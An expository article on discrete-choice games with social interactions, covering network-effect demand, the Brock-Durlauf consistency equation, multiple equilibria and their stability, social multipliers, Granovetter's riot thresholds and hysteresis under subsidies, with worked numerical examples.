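# Collective Choice Among Many Interacting Agents: Thresholds and Coordination in Dynamic Discrete-Choice Games

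## What the problem is and the tools it needs

A collective choice problem arises when many people each pick one of a few alternatives, and how good an alternative is for each person depends on how many others pick it. Examples include adopting a technical standard or currency, joining a riot and voting in an election. Economists, sociologists and control engineers study these problems as discrete-choice games. The choices are discrete because people decide which option to take, not how much of it, and the problem is a game because each person's best option depends on what the others do. In dynamic versions, people also act over time and may wait, move gradually towards an option or face a penalty for switching. The aim is to work out what a large population ends up choosing and how far its members' own preferences determine the outcome.

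People's preferences sometimes do little to determine what they collectively choose. In January 2021 WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy, which set out the information it shared with its parent company Facebook, and millions of its users installed rivals such as Signal and Telegram. Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?*, which summarises research by Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose, reports that about 26 per cent of users wanted to switch because of the update. Only a quarter of those succeeded, and 0.5 per cent of users uninstalled WhatsApp. The researchers blame mainly network effects (an app is of little use if one's contacts are elsewhere), though they also mention differences in features and a feeling of losing control over which contacts were on which app. A forecast of WhatsApp's losses based on what users said they wanted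 would have been far too high.

Rohlfs (1974) worked out this logic at Bell Laboratories long before the apps existed, in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*, with video telephony as the main example. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs’ 1974 Model of Facebook*, illustrates it with two pairs of people, each of whom wants to talk only to the other member of their pair. If the price is low enough, then with the same tastes and the same price there are four sets of subscribers that nobody wants to leave or join: no one, the first pair, the second pair, and all four people.

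In Rohlfs's version for a large population, the service is worth f × w to a person with taste w when a fraction f of the population subscribes. Tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the price is p. A person subscribes if fw is at least p, so the fraction who want to subscribe is 1 − p/f, and a subscriber base of size f sustains itself only if f = 1 − p/f. If p = 0.16, this equation has two solutions, f = 0.2 and f = 0.8. The service could also stay empty, since it is worth nothing to anyone when nobody else subscribes. Knowing the price and every person's w is therefore not enough to tell whether the service will have no customers, a fifth of the population or four fifths. Above a price of 1/4, only the empty service remains, even though three quarters of the population would pay more than 1/4 if everybody else subscribed.

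### Payoffs, games and equilibrium

A game specifies a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that sums up whatever the player cares about in the outcome, such as money, convenience or company. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can raise her payoff by changing only her own action. Games with large populations usually require a slightly looser notion, the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only her own action.

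*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) gives about the simplest game with several equilibria. Two players each choose an apple or a banana, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, both choosing apple and both choosing banana, and something outside the payoffs has to determine which one occurs. The better-known prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the theory predicts a single outcome. Each of two suspects does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and serve three years, although they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

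It can be hard to tell which of these a real population is in. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with American college students in which the answers had real stakes, and *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports the amounts. TikTok users would pay $55 on average for four weeks of access, and $39 if fewer others on campus were using it. Yet the same users would pay $24 on average to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, including themselves. The drop from $55 to $39 indicates a coordination problem, because the app is worth more to users when others are on it. But $39 is still well above zero. If the amount stayed positive however few users remained, students who had all left TikTok would return to it, and their situation would be closer to a prisoner's dilemma.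 The experiment did not measure what access is worth when nobody else on campus uses the app, so it cannot settle which situation the students are in. It does establish that a person's decision to use a service, taking everyone else's use as given, is poor evidence that she is glad the service exists.

### Tastes, social influence and the coding of choices

Games more realistic than toy examples need a payoff that allows for differences between people. The standard approach comes from discrete choice models, which economists and transport planners developed to predict choices such as who drives to work and who takes the bus. Part of the payoff is common to everyone (or to everyone of a given type), and the rest is a random taste term that varies from person to person. This term represents whatever the analyst cannot observe, and does not imply that people choose at random.

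Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, added social influence to this kind of model. Code one option as +1 and the other as −1, and write ω for a person's choice. A simple form of the payoff is

payoff(ω) = hω + Jωm + ξ(ω)

The private payoff h is half the difference in payoff between +1 and −1 before any social influence. The mean choice m is what a person expects the average of everyone's choices to be. The interaction strength J measures how much an option's payoff rises as others choose it, and ξ(ω) is the person's random taste for option ω. She picks +1 when h + Jm exceeds half the difference between her taste for −1 and her taste for +1. If F(z) is the share of people for whom that half-difference is at most z, a randomly chosen person picks +1 with probability F(h + Jm).

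Choices follow payoffs more closely when tastes vary less. The parameter β, the choice sharpness, is high when random differences in taste are small. Suppose the private advantage of choosing +1 is h = 0.1, and J = 0. If the half-difference in taste is spread evenly from −1 to 1, 55 per cent of people choose +1, but if it is spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.2, 75 per cent do.

When J is positive, an option gains value as others take it, which economists call strategic complementarity. When J is negative, people avoid the crowd, which is called strategic substitutability. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, includes free-riding on a public good and the wish for social distinction among the examples. J does not specify why others matter. They may provide conversation or protection against predators, or people may just want to avoid their disapproval. Simon Fraser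 University's *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* treats this as a defining feature of the whole family of models, in which the modeller assumes the dependence on others without deriving it from something deeper. A related literature on herding, which began in 1992 with papers by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, derives the dependence from people treating others' choices as information about which option is better.

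The share of the population choosing +1 is (1 + m)/2, so m = 0 is an even split, m = 0.6 means 80 per cent and m = −0.6 means 20 per cent. Many authors, including Volpe, instead code choices as 0 and 1 and attach the social term only to option 1. That is natural for joining a service, where staying out is worth the same whatever others do, while the symmetric ±1 coding suits two rival services. Either coding can describe the same behaviour, but the parameters change. If s is the share choosing option 1, the payoff difference 2h + 2Jm becomes (2h − 2J) + 4Js. An interaction strength of 1 in the first coding is therefore 4 in the second, so anyone who compares estimates of J across papers without checking the coding can be out by a factor of four. The private term changes too, and a population with no private leaning (h = 0) in the first coding appears in the second to have a private payoff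 of −2J against option 1.

### The mean-field idea

In a population of a million, each person's payoff depends on 999,999 other decisions, too many for any player or analyst to track. The mean-field approach replaces these decisions with their average, m. One person's switch from −1 to +1 moves m by 2/N in a population of N, which is 0.1 among twenty people but two millionths among a million. Random variation in other people's tastes matters more, but its effect also shrinks as the population grows. If people choose independently and split about evenly, m typically differs from its expected value by about 1/√N, or 0.1 for a hundred people and 0.001 for a million. So a person in a large population loses almost nothing by treating m as a fixed number that she cannot affect, much as a shopper treats the price of bread.

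One of the first examples in the mean field literature, which Guo and Laurière retell, is about when a meeting starts. The organisers announce a time, but the meeting begins only once a certain proportion of people have arrived. People dislike both being late and sitting in an empty room, so each person needs to predict the actual starting time, but not who in particular will be there. The actual starting time, in turn, depends on everybody's predictions.

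That last step is the consistency condition: the population behaviour that people expect has to be the behaviour that their choices produce. In the two-option model it reads

m = 2F(h + Jm) − 1

where the m on the right is the expected average and the m on the left is the one that results. Take again tastes that run evenly from −1 to 1, with h = 0.1. As long as the right-hand side stays between −1 and 1, the condition is just m = 0.1 + Jm. With J = 0.5 the only solution is m = 0.2, so social influence has doubled the lead that private tastes alone would give. With J = 1.5 there are three: m = 1, m = −0.2 and m = −1. In the last of these the entire population chooses the option that 55 per cent of them privately like less, and no one has a reason to move. (With the bell-shaped taste distribution that Brock and Durlauf use, the condition turns into an equation in the hyperbolic tangent, and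 several solutions can appear only once βJ exceeds 1.)

Volpe offers two readings of a consistent expectation. In the first, people cannot observe everyone's choice, because all act at once or the group is too large, so they respond to what they expect. In the second, they respond to a social norm, the behaviour of a typical member, and disregard individual departures from it. Both readings assume that the expectation is correct on average, which is a strong assumption about a new product or a sudden crisis but a much milder one about a settled habit. Herbert Simon studied a similar consistency problem in 1954, when he asked whether a pollster can publish an accurate election forecast if voters react to it. He found that an accurate forecast is possible but that there may be several, in which case a pollster whom the public believed could choose the winner by choosing which forecast to publish.

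An equilibrium of the infinite population is useful only if it is also approximately an equilibrium in a large finite one. Guo and Laurière prove this for games that unfold over time, assuming that payoffs vary continuously with the population's behaviour and that the crowd does not affect how an individual's own situation evolves. If everyone in a large enough finite population follows the mean-field strategy, no one can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy based on the time and her own situation. The converse can fail. In some known examples, equilibria of finite populations do not approach any mean-field equilibrium as the population grows.

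### Time and foresight

The models so far are static. People choose once, and the analyst looks for choices that are consistent with one another. Often the analyst also wants to know how a population reaches such an outcome. The simplest approach is to assume that people are myopic, meaning that they respond to current or most recent choices and don't forecast. In Rohlfs's example with p = 0.16, suppose people in each period decide based on last period's subscriber base. If the base starts at 30 per cent, it grows to 47, 66, 76 and 79 per cent and then approaches 80. If it starts at 19 per cent, it falls to 16 and then to zero. The solution at 20 per cent is thus a tipping point, and the service's "critical mass" problem is to get past it.

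Schmalensee points out that myopia was reasonable in Rohlfs's setting. Bell customers in the 1970s rented their equipment and could leave at little cost, so the future had no bearing on their decision to subscribe. But someone who must commit or pay to switch, like the buyer of an early fax machine or a Betamax video recorder, has to consider what the population will do later. A forward-looking agent therefore chooses a plan for the whole period based on the path she expects the population to take. In a mean field game, every agent plans this way, and consistency requires that their plans together produce the whole path they assumed.

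### Where the models come from

The field grew out of two lines of research. The first began with Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation in 1971 and on binary choices with side effects on others in 1973, which showed how mild individual preferences can tip a whole neighbourhood. His book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) generalised the idea. Also in 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of riots in which each person joins once enough others have. Brock and Durlauf, in a 1995 working paper published in 2001, restated this tradition with random tastes and consistent expectations, using mathematics from the physics of magnets. The second line comes from control theory and differential equations. Around 2006, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé, introduced mean field games. Conference papers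 in 2014 and 2015 brought the two lines together, and *A Dynamic Game Model of Collective Choice in Multi-Agent Systems* (Salhab, Malhamé and Le Ny, 2015) extended them. In its model, inspired partly by honey bees searching for a nest site, agents must reach one of several destinations by a deadline while saving effort and staying near the group. Work on both lines continues. Volpe allows people to conform to some groups and set themselves apart from others. *Symmetry-breaking in a discrete-choice LQG mean-field game* (Rezaei Lori and Grover, 2026) proves, for a version with two equally good destinations, that a strong enough pull towards the group produces equilibria in which most agents go the same way.

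### The questions, in order

An analyst who faces a new case has to answer a series of questions in the right order. The analyst needs to know whether there is more than one equilibrium before asking which will occur. Data on a population with several possible outcomes are also hard to interpret without a model of how those outcomes arise.

1. What does each person gain from each option, and does an option gain or lose value as others take it?
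2. Which population averages reproduce themselves when people expect them?
3. How strong must the interaction be before there is more than one such average?
4. Do people look ahead, and what does it cost them to switch or to wait?
5. If several equilibria exist, which one will a finite population reach from where it now stands?
6. Would a planner who cared about everyone's payoff pick the same outcome, and if not, what would move the population?
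7. How large is the interaction strength in the data, and how can one tell it from the other reasons why people in the same group act alike?

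## Finding the equilibria of a choice between two options

To solve the consistency condition m = 2F(h + Jm) − 1, the analyst must first choose a distribution of tastes. A uniform distribution keeps the algebra short, but it limits tastes to a fixed range, which is why the whole population could end up on one side in the earlier example. Brock and Durlauf instead chose the logistic distribution, which leaves some people on each side in every equilibrium and gives an equation that can be worked through almost entirely by hand.

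### From payoffs to one equation

With the payoff hω + Jωm + ξ(ω), a person picks +1 if 2(h + Jm) exceeds ε = ξ(−1) − ξ(+1), her taste for −1 over +1. With logistic tastes, the share of people whose ε is at most z is 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), so half the population has an ε between about −1.1/β and 1.1/β. Putting z = 2(h + Jm) gives the choice probability:

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(h + Jm)))

Her expected choice is P(+1) − P(−1). This simplifies to tanh(βh + βJm), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that climbs from −1 to +1 and passes through zero with a slope of 1. If everyone has the same h and expects the same m, her expected choice is also the average of a large population. Consistency then requires

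m = tanh(βh + βJm)

When β = 1, h = 0.1 and J = 1.5, an expected even split leads 55 per cent of people to choose +1. If they expect 75 per cent to choose +1, 85 per cent do. Neither expectation matches the resulting share, and the task is to find the expectations that do.

Physicists had this equation long before economists did. Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski derive it in *Curie-Weiss magnet* (2013) for a block of particles that each point up or down and tend to align with all the others. The outside magnetic field corresponds to h, and temperature to 1/β. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) gives a similar example of a restaurant whose customers like it better when it is full, and notes that writers on social interactions have rediscovered the underlying equation many times.

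The choice sharpness β has two readings that lead to the same equation. In the first, each person has a fixed taste and β measures how much tastes vary across the population. In the second, each person draws a new taste, or makes a new error, every time she chooses. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (Holehouse and Pollitt, 2022) uses the second reading and calls β the agents' rationality. At β = 0 people change their minds at the same rate whatever they stand to gain, and at very high β they only change to the better option. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007) gives three conditions for the two readings to produce the same population behaviour: the choice probabilities in the second must match the distribution of tastes in the first, people must respond repeatedly and myopically to the current average,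 and the population must be infinite. Even then, individuals behave differently. If 5 per cent choose −1 in equilibrium, they are the same people every time under the first reading, whereas under the second everyone spends a twentieth of her time at −1. Telling the two apart would require surveying the same people at least twice.

### One crossing or three

Plotting the right-hand side of the equation against m shows the solutions as the points where the curve crosses the 45-degree line, on which the two sides are equal.

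There is always at least one crossing. Since tanh lies strictly between −1 and 1, the curve is above the line at m = −1 and below it at m = 1, and a continuous curve cannot get from one side to the other without crossing. (With several types of people the same conclusion needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Volpe uses.)

The number of crossings depends on the curve's slope, which is K(1 − tanh²(βh + Km)), where K = βJ. When J is positive, the slope is at most K and equals K only where the curve passes through zero. If K is also at most 1, the curve's height minus the line's falls as m rises, so the two cross only once. When J is negative, the curve itself falls as m rises, so there is again a single crossing.

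When K is greater than 1 and h = 0, the curve still meets the line at the origin, so m = 0 is a solution. But the curve is steeper than the line there, so it lies above the line just to the right. By m = 1 it is below the line, so the two must cross somewhere in between and, by symmetry, once on the left. At K = 1.5 these outer crossings are at m = ±0.859, which means that 93 per cent of the population choose one option even though people have no private leaning on average. The outer crossings move away from zero quickly as K rises above 1, and at K = 1.1 the split is already 75 to 25.

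The critical interaction strength is therefore J = 1/β. Blume, Brock and colleagues (2010) explain in *Identification of Social Interactions* why this threshold depends on the spread of tastes. When tastes vary a lot, many people have such strong preferences that no plausible average choice would change their own, and too few others remain for expectations to become self-fulfilling. The condition βJ = 1 is specific to the logistic distribution, and other distributions have other thresholds.

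Social influence can also have a large effect when K is below the threshold. With βh = 0.1, 55 per cent choose +1 if there is no interaction, while at K = 0.9 the only equilibrium has 75 per cent choosing +1. A lopsided outcome therefore does not prove that another equilibrium exists.

### How large a private payoff a population can ignore

K above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for three solutions. Increasing h from zero shifts the curve to the left and so raises it everywhere. The upper crossing moves up, while the lower two approach each other, merge when the curve just touches the line, and disappear. Kochmański and colleagues draw the curve for K = 1.5 with fields of 0 and 0.1, and it crosses the line three times in both cases.

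The exact limit comes from turning the equation round. Apply the inverse function, artanh, to both sides and solve for the private payoff:

βh = artanh(m) − Km

Every m between −1 and 1 is an equilibrium for exactly one value of βh, so the number of equilibria at a given βh is the number of times the right-hand side takes that value. Its derivative is 1/(1 − m²) − K, which is zero at m = ±√(1 − 1/K). The expression therefore rises from minus infinity to a peak at the negative one of these points, falls to a trough at the positive one and rises again without limit. The height of the peak is

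H = √(K(K − 1)) − artanh√(1 − 1/K)

and the trough is at −H. There are three equilibria if |βh| is less than H and one if it is greater. If it equals H exactly there are two, a coincidence that any small change removes. Volpe proves the general version: for almost all taste distributions the number of equilibria is finite and odd.

H increases quickly with K. The table below is calculated from the formula. Its third column shows the share of people who would choose +1 at βh = H without social influence, and its last column shows the share who choose it in the lower equilibrium just before that equilibrium disappears.

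| K = βJ | H | Would choose +1 without social influence | Choose +1 at the edge of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.020 | 51% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 0.208 | 60% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.533 | 74% | 15% |
| 3 | 1.303 | 93% | 9% |

At K = 3, then, an option that nine in ten people would choose on its merits can remain the choice of fewer than one in ten. At K = 1.1, the lower equilibrium vanishes once slightly more than half of people would choose the option on its merits.

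Kochmański and colleagues give an equivalent formula for H and an approximation for K near 1, (2/3)(1 − 1/K)^(3/2). A series expansion shows that the exact limit is larger than this approximation, not smaller as they state. The gap is wide even at a moderate K of 1.5, where the approximation gives 0.128 and the exact limit is 0.208. An analyst who relied on the approximation would miss the second equilibrium in many populations.

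### Which solutions last

For K = 1.5 and βh = 0.1, which is inside the band, the consistency condition has three solutions, m = 0.894, m = −0.206 and m = −0.801. They correspond to 95, 40 and 10 per cent of the population choosing +1. The difference between them shows only when the population starts at some other value of m.

If people are myopic and 45 per cent choose +1 at the start, the share rises in successive rounds to 48, 51, 57, 65, 75 and 84 per cent, and eventually settles at 95. If 35 per cent choose +1 at the start, the share falls to 33, 31, 28, 24 and 21 per cent, and eventually settles at 10. Payoffs and tastes are the same in both populations, so the final difference of 85 points results from the initial difference of 10.

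The general proof assumes only that J is positive, which makes the curve rise. Let L, M and U be the three solutions, from lowest to highest. The curve is above the line to the left of L and between M and U, and below it between L and M and to the right of U. If the average starts between M and U, it rises in every round because the curve is above the line, but it stays below U because a rising curve reaches the height U only at m = U. The average therefore converges to a limit. Because the curve is continuous, that limit must be a solution, and U is the only one the average can reach by rising from between M and U. The same argument shows that a population starting to the right of U falls to U, and that one starting on either side of L, but below M, converges to L. Any population that doesn't start exactly at M therefore converges to L or U.

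These results don't require everyone to revise at once. In Holehouse and Pollitt's model, people revise one at a time, at a rate that increases with what they stand to gain. In a large population, m then changes at a rate proportional to tanh(βh + βJm) − m, so it rises and falls for the same values of m as before. Volpe suggests that the rounds of revision can instead take place in people's heads. If people share a first guess about the average, they can each work out the responses to it, then the responses to those, and so on, arriving at a stable equilibrium before anybody has acted. History still matters, but only through its effect on the first guess.

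An equilibrium is stable if the slope of the curve there is below 1. The slope at an equilibrium is K(1 − m²), which is the number of further people who switch in the next round for each person who has just switched. In the example it is 0.30 at the upper equilibrium, 0.54 at the lower one and 1.44 at the middle one. If 100 people switch by chance, 30 others follow in the next round at the upper equilibrium and 144 at the middle one. Volpe's condition extends this test to populations with many types of people. An equilibrium is then stable if the overall strength of the feedback is below 1, where each type's response is weighted by how many of its members are close to indifference.

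Physicists have a further rule for choosing among the solutions, but it does not carry over easily. Kochmański and colleagues advise readers to omit the negative solutions when the field is positive, because only the positive one gives the magnet its lowest possible free energy. In the example, this would discard the equilibrium at 10 per cent, although myopic populations that start below 40 per cent go there and stay. Ostasiewicz, Tyc and colleagues, in *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions*, warn against taking the analogy this far, since social science has no law like that of maximal entropy to give "temperature" and "equilibrium" a firm meaning. The physicists' rule has some use for finite populations, in which random changes of mind eventually move the population from one outer equilibrium to the other, though this can take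 an extremely long time.

An analyst should discard the middle, unstable solution as a forecast. Volpe treats the stable equilibria as the ones a researcher observes and the unstable one as a tipping point between them, and Gordon and colleagues likewise ignore unstable solutions when they compute demand. Standard software, however, can return the middle solution without any warning. In this example, Newton's method, a common way to solve equations numerically, goes from an even split to m = −0.206 in a single step, while repeatedly applying the population's response from the same starting point leads to m = 0.894. Anyone solving the equation by computer should therefore start from several points, including both ends of the range, and check the slope at each solution.

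### The social multiplier

Suppose a subsidy or an advertising campaign raises the private payoff h slightly. If people's expectations stayed where they were, the average would change by β(1 − m²) for each unit of h. But expectations move too, and differentiating both sides of the equation takes account of this:

dm/dh = β(1 − m²)(1 + J dm/dh)

Solving for dm/dh gives

dm/dh = β(1 − m²) / (1 − βJ(1 − m²))

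The numerator is the direct effect, and the factor 1/(1 − βJ(1 − m²)) is the social multiplier, which measures how much social interaction enlarges that effect. Each person who switches brings along βJ(1 − m²) others, so the multiplier is the sum of the first switchers, those who follow them, those who follow the followers, and so on. Kochmański and colleagues give the same formula for how strongly a magnet responds to a field.

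In the example, the multiplier is 1.4 at the upper equilibrium and 2.2 at the lower one. The same small campaign is amplified more where +1 is unpopular, because more people there are near indifference. The formula gives −2.3 at the middle solution, which is the tipping point. Making +1 more attractive lowers the tipping point, so a smaller initial following is enough for +1 to take over. It does not reduce +1's following in any population. A forecast with the wrong sign is often the first indication that somebody has used the middle solution by mistake.

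The multiplier grows without limit towards the edge of the band. There m² = 1 − 1/K, so K(1 − m²) is exactly 1 and the denominator is zero. Follow the lower equilibrium in the example as βh rises. At βh = 0.1 it has 10 per cent choosing +1, and at 0.2 it has 18 per cent and a multiplier of 7.6. At 0.21 the lower equilibrium no longer exists, and the only one left has 96 per cent choosing +1. A study of the campaign's effect between 0.1 and 0.2 would have found a modest response and given little hint of what one more small step would do. The change is not immediate either. Just past the edge the curve still almost touches the line, so a myopic population creeps through the region around 20 per cent and needs several dozen rounds to get clear of it. (Cutting the payoff back to 0.2 afterwards would not bring the old share back, which is a case of hysteresis.)

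The response to a private advantage is also unusually strong at K = 1 and h = 0, where the second and third equilibria are about to appear. An advantage of βh = 0.001 would raise the share choosing the favoured option from 50 to 50.05 per cent if individuals were isolated, but raises it to 57 per cent at K = 1.

### Comparing interaction strengths

An estimate of J alone is not enough to determine how many equilibria there are. With J = 2 and β = 0.4, K is 0.8 and there is one equilibrium. With J = 0.5 and β = 3, K is 1.5 and there can be three, even though J is only a quarter as large. J also depends on the units of payoff. Measuring payoffs in euros instead of cents divides J by 100 and multiplies β by 100, which leaves their product, K, unchanged.

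Blume and colleagues state the condition for three equilibria as a limit on |h| that depends on βJ. In their equation, however, the private payoff enters as βh, so H is the limit on β|h|, and the limit on |h| itself is H/β. This limit can differ between two populations with the same K = βJ. At K = 1.5, the second stable equilibrium exists only while |h| is below 0.208 if β = 1 and J = 1.5, or below 0.069 if β = 3 and J = 0.5.

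Converting between codings changes the threshold as well as the parameters. Because of the factor of four between them, several equilibria become possible in the 0/1 coding when β times the interaction strength exceeds 4. Gordon and colleagues use the 0/1 coding but measure the interaction in standard deviations of taste, so the same threshold is 2.205 for logistic tastes. A reader who compares a strength of 1.5 in their notation with 1 will wrongly expect multiple equilibria, since K is only 0.68. The centre of the band also moves, from a private payoff of zero to minus half the interaction strength in the 0/1 coding.

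Authors also differ in how they write the social part of the payoff. The version used here rewards a person in proportion to how many others choose as she does. Others impose a penalty for standing out, −(J/2)(ω − m)². Blume and colleagues show that the choice between the two makes no difference to behaviour. Expanding the square gives

−(J/2)(ω − m)² = Jωm − (J/2)(1 + m²)

because ω² is 1 for both options. The last term is the same whatever the person chooses, so it cancels when she compares them. With J = 1.5 and m = 0.894, the proportional form gives 1.34 for going along with the majority and −1.34 for standing out. The penalty form gives −0.01 and −2.69. Both differences are 2.68, and the choice probabilities, equilibria and multiplier are therefore identical. Volpe points out the same equivalence for 0/1 choices, but there ω² equals ω, so the expansion leaves an extra −Jω/2 that the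 analyst has to add to the private payoff. Data on choices cannot show which form is right. It matters for welfare, though, since in one form a unanimous crowd gives its members something they value, and in the other it merely spares them a penalty.

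## Populations whose members differ: individual thresholds and sudden jumps

Analysts rarely know how tastes are distributed in the population they study, and they use the logistic curve mainly for convenience. Much of the analysis survives without it. Suppose people decide whether to join a car-sharing scheme, and each has a fixed taste θ for it, which averages zero across the population. Joining is worth h + θ + Jp to a person when a share p of the population has joined, and staying out is worth nothing. She joins if θ exceeds −h − Jp. If F(x) is the share of people whose taste is at most x, consistency requires

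p = 1 − F(−h − Jp)

Choices are coded 0/1 here, so J is four times as large as in the ±1 coding, and h is the average private payoff from joining when nobody else has joined.

The right-hand side has slope J·f(−h − Jp), where the density f measures how many people have tastes close to a given value. As before, there is a single equilibrium at every h if the slope always stays below 1, which here means that J times the highest value of f is below 1. Otherwise, consider the value of h at which a given p is an equilibrium. As p rises, that value changes at the rate 1/f − J. With a single-peaked density the rate is positive at first, negative around the peak and positive again, so some values of h belong to three different shares. Several equilibria are therefore possible at some h if

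J · max f > 1

The density of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ peaks at 1/(σ√(2π)), which makes the condition J > 2.507σ. (Logistic tastes have a peak of β/4, which gives back βJ > 1 in the ±1 coding.)

### Thresholds

A person with taste θ joins once p reaches her individual threshold, −(h + θ)/J. The right-hand side of the consistency condition is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below p. An analyst who knows the thresholds can predict the outcome without knowing the payoffs that produce them.

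In Schelling's models of residential segregation, a household's threshold is the number of its own group who must leave the neighbourhood before it leaves too, and each departure may push the next least tolerant household to go. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, took this idea from Schelling and applied it to riots, strikes, voting and the spread of birth control, among other things. In his best-known example, each person in a crowd of 100 will riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. The two crowds differ by only one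 person, but a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

The example is deliberately fragile because each rioter brings in exactly one more, so the curve runs along the 45-degree line and any gap stops the process. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large city with this distribution of thresholds. About half would produce one rioter or none, because they have nobody with threshold 0, or only one such person and nobody with threshold 1. Two identical cities could therefore have very different histories of rioting.

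Sudden jumps also occur when thresholds are distributed smoothly. Granovetter next gave the crowd normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 per cent, and counted anyone with a threshold below zero as an instigator. As the standard deviation increases, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Solving the equation confirms that the low equilibrium, by then at 6 per cent, disappears at 12.2. The riot stops at 4 per cent when the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone joins when it is 12.5.

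The equation suggests an explanation for this abrupt change, although Granovetter saw no obvious sociological one. In payoff terms J is about eight times σ, far above 2.507σ, so a full riot is already an equilibrium when the standard deviation is 12, but a crowd that starts with no rioters cannot reach it. Raising the standard deviation to 12.5 increases the share of instigators only from 1.9 to 2.3 per cent, but it also adds people with thresholds of 5 or 10 per cent, and together these changes allow the crowd to reach a full riot. The average threshold stays at 25 per cent, so a survey that reported only the average would not reveal the cause.

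### What the shape of tastes changes

Gordon and colleagues worked out which of these results hold for any distribution of tastes. When the distribution has a single peak, the critical interaction strength is always 1/max f, so it depends on how many people have similar tastes and not only on σ. It is 2.21σ for logistic tastes, 2.51σ for normal ones and 3.46σ for uniform ones, which are not concentrated in the middle.

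Above the critical strength, an extra euro of J lowers each edge of the band with two stable equilibria by p euros of h, where p is the share who have joined at the equilibrium that is about to disappear. The edge where the low equilibrium disappears barely moves, because few people have joined there, while the edge where the high equilibrium disappears moves by almost a euro, because nearly everyone has. Near the critical strength, the jump grows with the square root of J's excess over it and the width of the band with the excess to the power 3/2, so the jump is already large while the band is still very narrow. These powers are the same for any smooth peak.

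Tastes with two peaks can produce a third stable outcome in the middle. Suppose half the population are enthusiasts, whose tastes centre on +€10 a month, and half are sceptics, centred on −€10, with a standard deviation of €2 within each half. If J is €30 and h is −€15, there are three stable equilibria, in which practically nobody, half the population or practically everyone joins. The tipping points between them are at 12 and 88 per cent. A scheme that reaches 50 per cent has recruited the enthusiasts and stays there unless something brings in three quarters of the sceptics at once, even if its earlier growth suggested that it would take over.

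Gordon and colleagues give a graphical rule for such cases, which uses a horizontal line drawn at height 1/J across the density of tastes. The number of stable branches is one plus the number of times the density rises through the line. A peak that stays below the line has no effect, and two peaks count as one if the valley between them stays above it. The rule counts branches across all values of h, so some may be missing at any particular h.

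### Raising the payoff and lowering it again

Suppose tastes for the car-sharing scheme are normally distributed with a standard deviation of €10 a month, and J is €40. There are then two stable equilibria when h is between −€23.66 and −€16.34. The table shows how a large myopic population responds as the city slowly raises h with a subsidy and then slowly withdraws the subsidy.

| Average private payoff h | Share joining as h rises | Share joining as h falls |
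|---|---|---|
| −€24 | 1% | 1% |
| −€23 | 1% | 91% |
| −€20 | 3% | 97% |
| −€17 | 9% | 99% |
| −€16 | 99% | 99% |

On the way up, the share reaches 17 per cent at −€16.34 and then jumps to 99 per cent. On the way down, it is still 83 per cent at −€23.66 and then falls to 1 per cent. The two paths form a hysteresis loop.

If h is −€20 without a subsidy, a temporary subsidy of €3 a month raises membership from 3 to 9 per cent, and membership falls back to 3 per cent when the subsidy ends. A subsidy of €4 triggers a jump to high membership, and 97 per cent remain members after it ends, provided the subsidy lasts until membership passes 50 per cent, the tipping point when h is −€20. That takes about twenty rounds of decisions. If the city stops paying before then, the larger subsidy also appears to fail, because membership returns to 3 per cent.

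### Fixed tastes and changing tastes

Physicists call the version with fixed tastes the random-field Ising model at zero temperature. Each particle in a magnet has its own fixed local field, which corresponds to θ, and flips when the sum of that field, the outside field and the pull of other particles changes sign. At zero temperature, no particle flips by chance. The ordinary Ising model corresponds to tastes that are drawn anew at each choice. In that model, all particles share the same outside field and flip partly at random.

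The versions with fixed and redrawn tastes can have the same equilibria in a very large population, but history affects them differently. In *Hysteresis and hierarchies*, Sethna, Dahmen and colleagues prove that a magnet with fixed local fields has "return-point memory". If the outside field backs off from its highest value so far and then returns to it, every particle returns to the state it had at that value. The proof assumes that particles only pull each other toward the same state and that the field changes slowly. Under the same conditions, if tastes were fixed and the city gave the €3 subsidy, withdrew it and gave it again, exactly the same people would join the second time. If tastes were redrawn, 9 per cent would join again, but they would be largely different people.

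Fixed tastes also let us trace the effect of a single joiner. Physicists use the term avalanche for the joiner and the chain of people who switch because of her. Sethna and colleagues derive the distribution of avalanche sizes when everyone responds to the average. If each joiner brings in 0.9 others on average, their formula gives a mean avalanche of ten people, which is the social multiplier. That mean combines many small avalanches with a few very large ones, and in 41 per cent of cases the first joiner brings in nobody.

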